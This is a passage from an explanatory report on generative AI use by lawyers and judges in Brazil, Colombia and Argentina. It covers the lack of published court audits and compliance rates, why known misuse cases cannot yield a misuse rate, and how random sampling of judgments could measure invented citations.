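Lawyers may use generative AI more often than judges, but the evidence is limited. AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro* describes a 2026 survey by the law school FGV Direito SP, in which about 80% of more than 1,800 legal professionals in Brazil said they used generative AI frequently, up from 55% in 2025. The respondents included judges, prosecutors, public defenders and managers as well as lawyers, so 80% is not the rate for lawyers alone.

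How often lawyers use chatbots doesn't show how often they misuse them, because a daily user may have learned to check everything, while someone trying one for the first time before a deadline may file whatever it produces. To measure compliance, researchers would have to ask lawyers whether they opened each source they cited or, preferably, check a sample of their filings.

Caseloads often explain why judges turn to AI and might skip the checks. Gutiérrez and Peralta quote a figure of more than 3,400 tutelas reaching Colombia's Constitutional Court every day, or over 800,000 in a year of 240 working days. Brazilian courts listed faster proceedings as a main aim of 105 of the 157 projects in the CNJ survey, and better decisions as a main aim of 51.

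No confirmed figures show whether judges with heavier caseloads break the AI rules more often. The closest count, of AI-assisted rulings in Río Negro's administrative courts, does not measure how carefully anyone reviewed those rulings. Overworked judges may plausibly verify less, but nobody seems to have tested this with Latin American data.

### The missing audits

As of December 2026, no Latin American court or judicial council is confirmed to have published an audit of how its judges use generative AI, and no compliance rate has been confirmed for any of the region's AI rules for courts. Internal audits may exist, since the protocol in San Juan, Argentina, provides for monitoring and audits, but the public cannot use them to judge how well the rules work.

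The closest figure to a disclosure count is the CNJ's 5.5% for Brazilian judges, reported by Motta, but it is not a compliance rate because disclosure is optional in Brazil. Colombia would be a better place to measure compliance because its Agreement requires disclosure. Researchers could search published judgments there for declarations, but they would also need to know how many judgments involved AI and should have contained one.

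Argentina lacks audits partly because it lacks clear rules for them. On 30 October 2026, Dergarabedian reported on a meeting about AI in the courts at the Universidad de San Andrés in Buenos Aires. He described large differences between provinces, gaps in the rules and a risk that judges would delegate decisions to unaudited algorithms. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This can make officials more candid about problems, but makes individual claims hard to check.

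In April, a study by the Argentine think tank CIPPEC (2026) similarly attributed several AI risks in the justice system to weak institutions as well as to the software. The institutional weaknesses included a lack of evaluation before use, little monitoring afterwards and weak audit mechanisms. In June, CIPPEC's *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026) argued that the most important gap was institutional, not technological. This fits the Brazilian data, in which even courts with working AI systems often lacked records or impact assessments.

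Public information about the systems themselves is also scarce. Courts had published performance reports for only 13 of the 157 Brazilian projects and had no reports for 70. A performance report might show how quickly a tool summarises files but not whether anyone checked the summaries.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate of misuse

Counting annulments, fines and disciplinary cases doesn't show how common misuse is, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the misuse and the court publishes the result. For example, ten known cases could come from 10,000 uses of AI, if 1% were improper and one in ten of those became public, or from 100,000 uses, if 10% were improper and one in a thousand of those became public.

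The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Invented citations and leftover chatbot phrases are easy to recognise, while a biased summary or a borrowed argument may leave no trace. Wealthier litigants can pay someone to check every reference, so errors in their cases are probably found more often. Some disciplinary outcomes remain confidential.

Comparing countries or years by the number of known cases is risky for the same reasons. If Colombia's courts began checking every citation, the number of known violations would probably rise even if lawyers became more careful. A country might have no known cases because people follow the rules or because nobody checks for violations.

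A random sample would avoid much of this problem. Suppose an auditor selected 1,000 recent judgments from across a country's courts, looked up every citation and found that 5% of the judgments cited at least one source that did not exist. The share among all recent judgments would then probably lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The auditor would still not know how many errors came from AI, since people also miscopy references, and would miss undisclosed AI use that left no false citation. But the courts could repeat the audit after a new rule took effect to see whether the share had fallen.
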